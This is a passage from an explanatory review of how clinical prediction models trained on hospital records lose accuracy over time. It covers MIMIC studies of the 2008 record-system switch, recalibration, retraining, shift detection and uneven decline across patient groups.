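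Grouping diagnosis codes into chapters is only loosely comparable to grouping bedside measurements into concepts. Heart rate is the same quantity in any software, but a diagnosis code depends on coding rules and habits, and a chapter is a much broader group than "white blood cell count". Some of the remaining shift may come from mapping errors, since the team did not check the mapping chapter by chapter. They also had to estimate each admission's year from MIMIC-IV's three-year ranges, with an error of up to a year, which may have made the break look sharper than it was. Their main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with the original ranges.

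### Robustness without manual grouping

Nestor, Goldenberg and Ghassemi, three members of the original team, later looked for a model that could handle changing inputs without expert mapping. Their 2022 paper, *Feature Restricted Group Dropout for Robust Electronic Health Record Predictions*, built on an idea from *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* (2019). An ordinary LSTM mixes all its inputs from the start, so one faulty column can disturb everything the network computes. The 2019 design processes each measurement separately, along with the inputs that describe its timing, and limits how the measurements interact.

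The 2022 paper applied this restriction to GRU-D and added a form of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This form removes the influence of entire measurements, so the model learns not to rely too heavily on any one of them. Nestor and colleagues reported that the restricted GRU-D may be more robust to certain disturbances, without manual work. But an LSTM was the best model in nearly half the cases.

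Dropout of this kind should help most when a few measurements disappear and the others stay the same. But in 2008 the codes for all the bedside measurements changed at once. A network trained only on CareVue data may tolerate missing columns well, but nothing in that data links column 220045 to heart rate.

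## What does later evidence imply for using such models in hospitals?

At the end of their 2019 paper, Nestor and colleagues warned that tests that ignore the year of care will consistently overestimate accuracy, and that nobody should expect a model built on undated records to carry over into clinical practice. Their results also suggest how to run such a model. For most of the model types, it worked best to group the measurements by clinical concept, retrain every year on all earlier patients, and test on the following year's patients. They reported this as a finding and did not propose it as a protocol for hospitals. On both tasks they preferred the simpler models, logistic regression and the random forest, to the neural networks.

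All of this evidence comes from one hospital and one change of software. Whether other hospitals need the same precautions depends on whether their models lose accuracy in the same way.

### Calibration fails more often than ranking

For their 2021 review, Guo and colleagues looked for studies that had tried to keep a clinical model accurate over time. Of 4,457 candidate publications, only 15 qualified. All eleven that measured calibration found that it got worse. Twelve measured how well the models ranked patients, typically by AUROC, and only three found a decline. All three used data from Beth Israel Deaconess, and two are the papers by Nestor and colleagues. The other nine each drew on several hospitals and found either no decline or an uncertain one.

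A drop in ranking performance as large as the 0.29 in Boston therefore looks unusual. But a similar drop at one hospital could be missed in data pooled from many, since hospitals rarely change software at the same time.

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, found much slower decay. It describes ten mortality models, each trained on a single year of data between 2008 and 2017 and tested on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, only about 0.03 lower than the 0.878 of the model trained on 2017 data. In their 2018 paper, Nestor and colleagues reported a loss of about 0.3 for models that used raw codes and went ten years without retraining.

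Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. The simplest repair that Guo and colleagues describe adds a constant to the logarithm of each patient's odds, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. A hospital needs only enough recent outcomes to estimate that one factor. In the earlier example, the infection rate falls from 20% to 5%, so the odds of infection fall from 0.25 to about 0.053, and the model's predicted odds need to be multiplied by 0.21. For a patient with a fever, this lowers the predicted odds from 2 to 0.42, which changes the outdated prediction of 67% to the correct 30%. The same factor also corrects the predictions for patients without a fever.

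In the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed, repairs of this kind restored calibration, often as well as full retraining did. They often did not improve the ranking of patients, because they leave them in the same order.

Only two of the 15 studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed tried to solve the problem by changing a model's inputs, and both were by Nestor and colleagues. Guo and colleagues concluded that manual grouping was the only such change that protected ranking. Their conclusion is not independent support for grouping, because it rests on one team's experiments with one hospital's switch of software.

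### The same hospital after 2008

MIMIC-IV gives researchers without special access a limited way to test models by date. It places each patient in one of four real three-year ranges: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 or 2017–2019. It leaves out the CareVue records, so researchers can't use it to repeat the experiment on the 2008 switch. They can use it to test how a model's performance changes over time while the bedside software stays the same.

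Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients from later years. The networks used data available four hours after a patient entered intensive care to predict death, a long stay, the start of invasive ventilation, and sepsis. Performance dropped most for sepsis, where the AUROC had fallen by 0.090 by 2017–2019 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101).

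Guo and colleagues expressed this loss in numbers of patients. They imagined 100 consecutive admissions in which 11 patients develop sepsis, and a model that raises an alarm when the predicted risk exceeds 10%.

| Training years | Test years | Missed cases, out of 11 | False alarms, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
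| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Clinicians who trusted the original test would get one more missed case and seven more false alarms than they expected. A model retrained on all the data up to 2016 catches two of the cases the old model misses and raises fewer false alarms. The last row is a best case that no hospital could achieve, because the model trains on patients from the same years as those it is tested on.

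The team also tried algorithms designed to learn patterns that hold in every period. One of these, invariant risk minimization, tries to learn an internal summary of each patient so that the same final prediction rule works best in every training period. Others push patient summaries from different periods toward similar distributions. None of the algorithms reliably beat ordinary training on the same years, though some did slightly better and others slightly worse.

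Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that it is hard to make a model robust without knowing what kind of shift to expect. The success of manual grouping fits that view, because the experts who merged the MIMIC-III codes knew what had changed.

Zhou and colleagues, who also used MIMIC-IV, predicted death in intensive care and found that AUROC stayed fairly stable over the years. They had to date each patient to the midpoint of a three-year range, which they note may have smoothed out changes in accuracy. Their result is reassuring about gradual change at this hospital, but it is not evidence about the effect of switching record systems.

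### Which years to train on

Zhou and colleagues went further than Nestor's team by training a model for each possible deployment date on the data available by then and testing it on every later period. This let them track how each model's performance changed over time. Besides MIMIC-IV, they used cancer registries, two sets of COVID-19 records, liver transplant candidates and chest X-rays. Models trained and tested on random splits mostly scored higher than any model a hospital could have had at the time. Nestor and colleagues' warning about such scores therefore holds well beyond their own dataset, even where models lose little accuracy.

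The team also compared models trained on all past data with models trained on only the four most recent periods. Those trained on all past data were generally more reliable as they aged. In MIMIC-IV and several other datasets, this advantage probably came from the amount of data, because it disappeared when the team reduced the full history to the same size as the four recent periods.

The exception was a national COVID-19 dataset from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where training on only the four most recent months worked better. This dataset had more than 940,000 hospital cases and few inputs, so a few months supplied enough cases to train a simple model, and recent cases were more useful than additional old ones. An intensive care unit with about 2,000 suitable stays a year, like the one in Boston, would not get enough cases from a few months.

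Training on old data can also help a model stay accurate when an input disappears. US cancer registries introduced a set of variables describing the extent of disease in 1988 and dropped it in 2003. Lung cancer models trained only on recent years lost accuracy in 2003, when their training data no longer included years before 1988. Models trained on the full history avoided the drop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to predict without the newer variables, using older ones that the registries still collected.

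Raw MIMIC-III codes offered no such fallback, because the 2008 switch replaced all the bedside codes at once. For abrupt changes, the paper on *dashi* (2026), a software library for describing dataset shift, recommends splitting the data at the event, then either training separate models or giving priority to the later records. That advice seems right when a hospital cannot reconcile the old and new records. If staff can map both sets of codes to the same concepts, the hospital can still use all its older records.

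Which model performs best can also depend on the kind of test. On random splits of the cancer data, a neural network did best or tied for best. In tests over time, logistic regression overtook it once the models were 30 years old for breast cancer, five for colon cancer and four for lung cancer. A hospital that expects to use a model for years without updating it should compare how candidates perform at that age as well as when they are new.

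Retraining a model more often does not always improve it. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Over a simulated deployment from 2018 to 2023, its AUROC averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Without retraining, the model ranked patients slightly better than it had in training, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital monitoring only AUROC would have missed this increase in error, which matters to bed managers.

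### Detecting a shift before the outcomes are known

Testing by date shows how well a model would have performed through past changes. *Validation is not enough* (2026) argues that even these tests are reliable only while conditions stay similar, which they rarely do once a model is in routine use. Yearly retraining is also slow. If a hospital retrains every January and changes its software in March, the model could run for ten months on data unlike its training data.

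Checking predictions against outcomes takes time too, because staff must wait to learn what happened to each patient. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, therefore looked for shifts in the data without using outcomes. Anna Goldenberg, who co-wrote both MIMIC-III papers, also co-wrote this one. The study covers 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto-area hospitals between 2010 and 2020. An LSTM network predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. The team trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020.

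Their detector works in three steps:

1. It runs a sample of patients from the training period through the model and stores the predictions.
2. It does the same for patients from the most recent 14 days.
3. It tests whether the two sets of predictions differ by more than chance would explain.

The detector found that the data at one hospital had shifted because of changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests. BNP is a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer is a marker of blood clots. The detector found no shift when two other hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. How often staff order a test can apparently affect a model more than a change in the test itself. The blood pressure code that Boston staff began to use more often in 2004 is a similar case. The detector also found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, although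 a comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier years had shown none.

A detector like this would probably have reacted quickly to the 2008 switch, because a model that receives only filler values gives nearly everyone the same risk. But if a new treatment saves patients whose readings look the same as before, the predictions do not change, and the detector does not react even though the predicted risks are now too high. So hospitals still need to check outcomes once they are available.

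Subasri and colleagues then used the detector to decide when to update the model. Updating it when the detector found a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best settings allowed an update every 120 days, using the previous 60 days of data. These updates adjust the existing model, so it can retain some of what it learned from earlier years. However, training it too long on new data made it lose older patterns.

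The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, which is hard to reconcile with its scores of 0.75 to 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. Subasri and colleagues caution that other hospitals would need to find their own settings, and that regulators have not clearly defined which parts of an authorised system may change.

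In their 2021 review, Guo and colleagues discussed a further risk of updating, that a model's mistakes can influence the data later versions learn from. For example, a false alarm may lead a doctor to record a diagnosis that the patient does not have, and the next version learns from that diagnosis as if it were correct. In one simulation study, retraining on all available data protected better against this problem.

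Hospitals have little practical guidance on monitoring and updating these models. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring but rarely specify how often to check a model, how large a decline should prompt action, or who is responsible. It cites a 2024 analysis in which 84% of implementation frameworks covered planning but only 24% covered improving a system after deployment. Most of the evidence for automated retraining comes from simulations and past data, as in Toronto.

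### Models designed to age slowly

If retraining is expensive or slow, a hospital could start with a model that loses accuracy more slowly. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a method for building one, ADAPT, in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*. ADAPT first fits a separate model to each past year and to the current one. It then forms weighted mixtures of these models and keeps those that still predict reasonably well for current patients. The remaining mixtures represent ways the link between inputs and outcome might change. ADAPT chooses the model whose worst performance across these possible changes is best.

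The team tested ADAPT by predicting which mental health patients would attempt suicide within a year, using records from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. To measure ageing, they took the amount by which a newly trained model's AUROC exceeded 0.5 and calculated what share of it an older model had lost.

| Method | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 2.6% | 7.7% |
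| Logistic regression on all past years | 5.1% | 12.1% |

If a newly trained model had an AUROC of 0.85, it would lose about 0.03 over eight years with ADAPT and about 0.04 with ordinary logistic regression. ADAPT's advantage is real but modest. The paper also reports similar short-term ageing when the team applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals.

ADAPT would be a poor substitute for grouping codes. Its inputs in this study already had related diagnosis codes merged into broader categories. It also assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present. Xiong and colleagues accept that an event such as a new pandemic would need other measures, and a complete change of codes, like the one in 2008, breaks the same assumption.

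### Uneven losses among patients

A model's average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy for some groups of patients. In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Nestor and colleagues broke down the accuracy of mortality prediction by gender, ethnicity and type of insurance. Accuracy was erratic for the smaller groups and generally held up less well in later years than it did for larger groups. It also declined more slowly for privately insured patients than for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The model did not use insurance type as an input, so the difference must have arisen indirectly, perhaps through differences in illness or in how staff recorded care.

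These results are weak evidence about any particular group. A group that made up 5% of the patients would have had around 100 stays and seven deaths in a typical year. With so few deaths, the standard error of a year's AUROC is roughly 0.1, so large swings could easily be due to chance. Nestor and colleagues attributed the erratic results among patients who paid for themselves or had other government insurance to a lack of training samples. They charted the comparison between private insurance and Medicaid but didn't state the size of the difference. That comparison is a reason to check for unequal decay elsewhere, but it is too little evidence to establish how unequal the decay was in Boston.

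The Toronto study also found that performance fell more for some groups of patients than for others. After the change in BNP testing, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A hospital that monitors only its overall score could miss a drop that large in a small group. Monitoring each group separately would help, though small hospitals may have to combine several years of data to get a usable estimate.

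Ghassemi has since argued more broadly against relying on averages. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, January 2026) quotes her as saying that the best average model in a new setting "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range comes from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), on which she is the last author. The 6% is from a dataset of photographs and drawings of objects, and the 75% is from chest X-rays.

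For the X-ray experiment, the team trained 1,800 models on images from several hospital systems and tested them on 71,433 images from another. Overall, models that did better on the original hospitals' images also did better on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. The team then searched for a large set of new images on which the opposite was true, and found one of 55,000 images with a correlation of −0.60. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some that affect the lining of the lungs.

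Salaudeen and colleagues deliberately searched for these sets, so the 75% describes how large such a set can be, not the share of patients the best model misdiagnosed. Their experiments also moved models between hospitals, image styles and other settings, so they do not show that the model that performs best on average at one hospital becomes the worst for some of its patients over the years.
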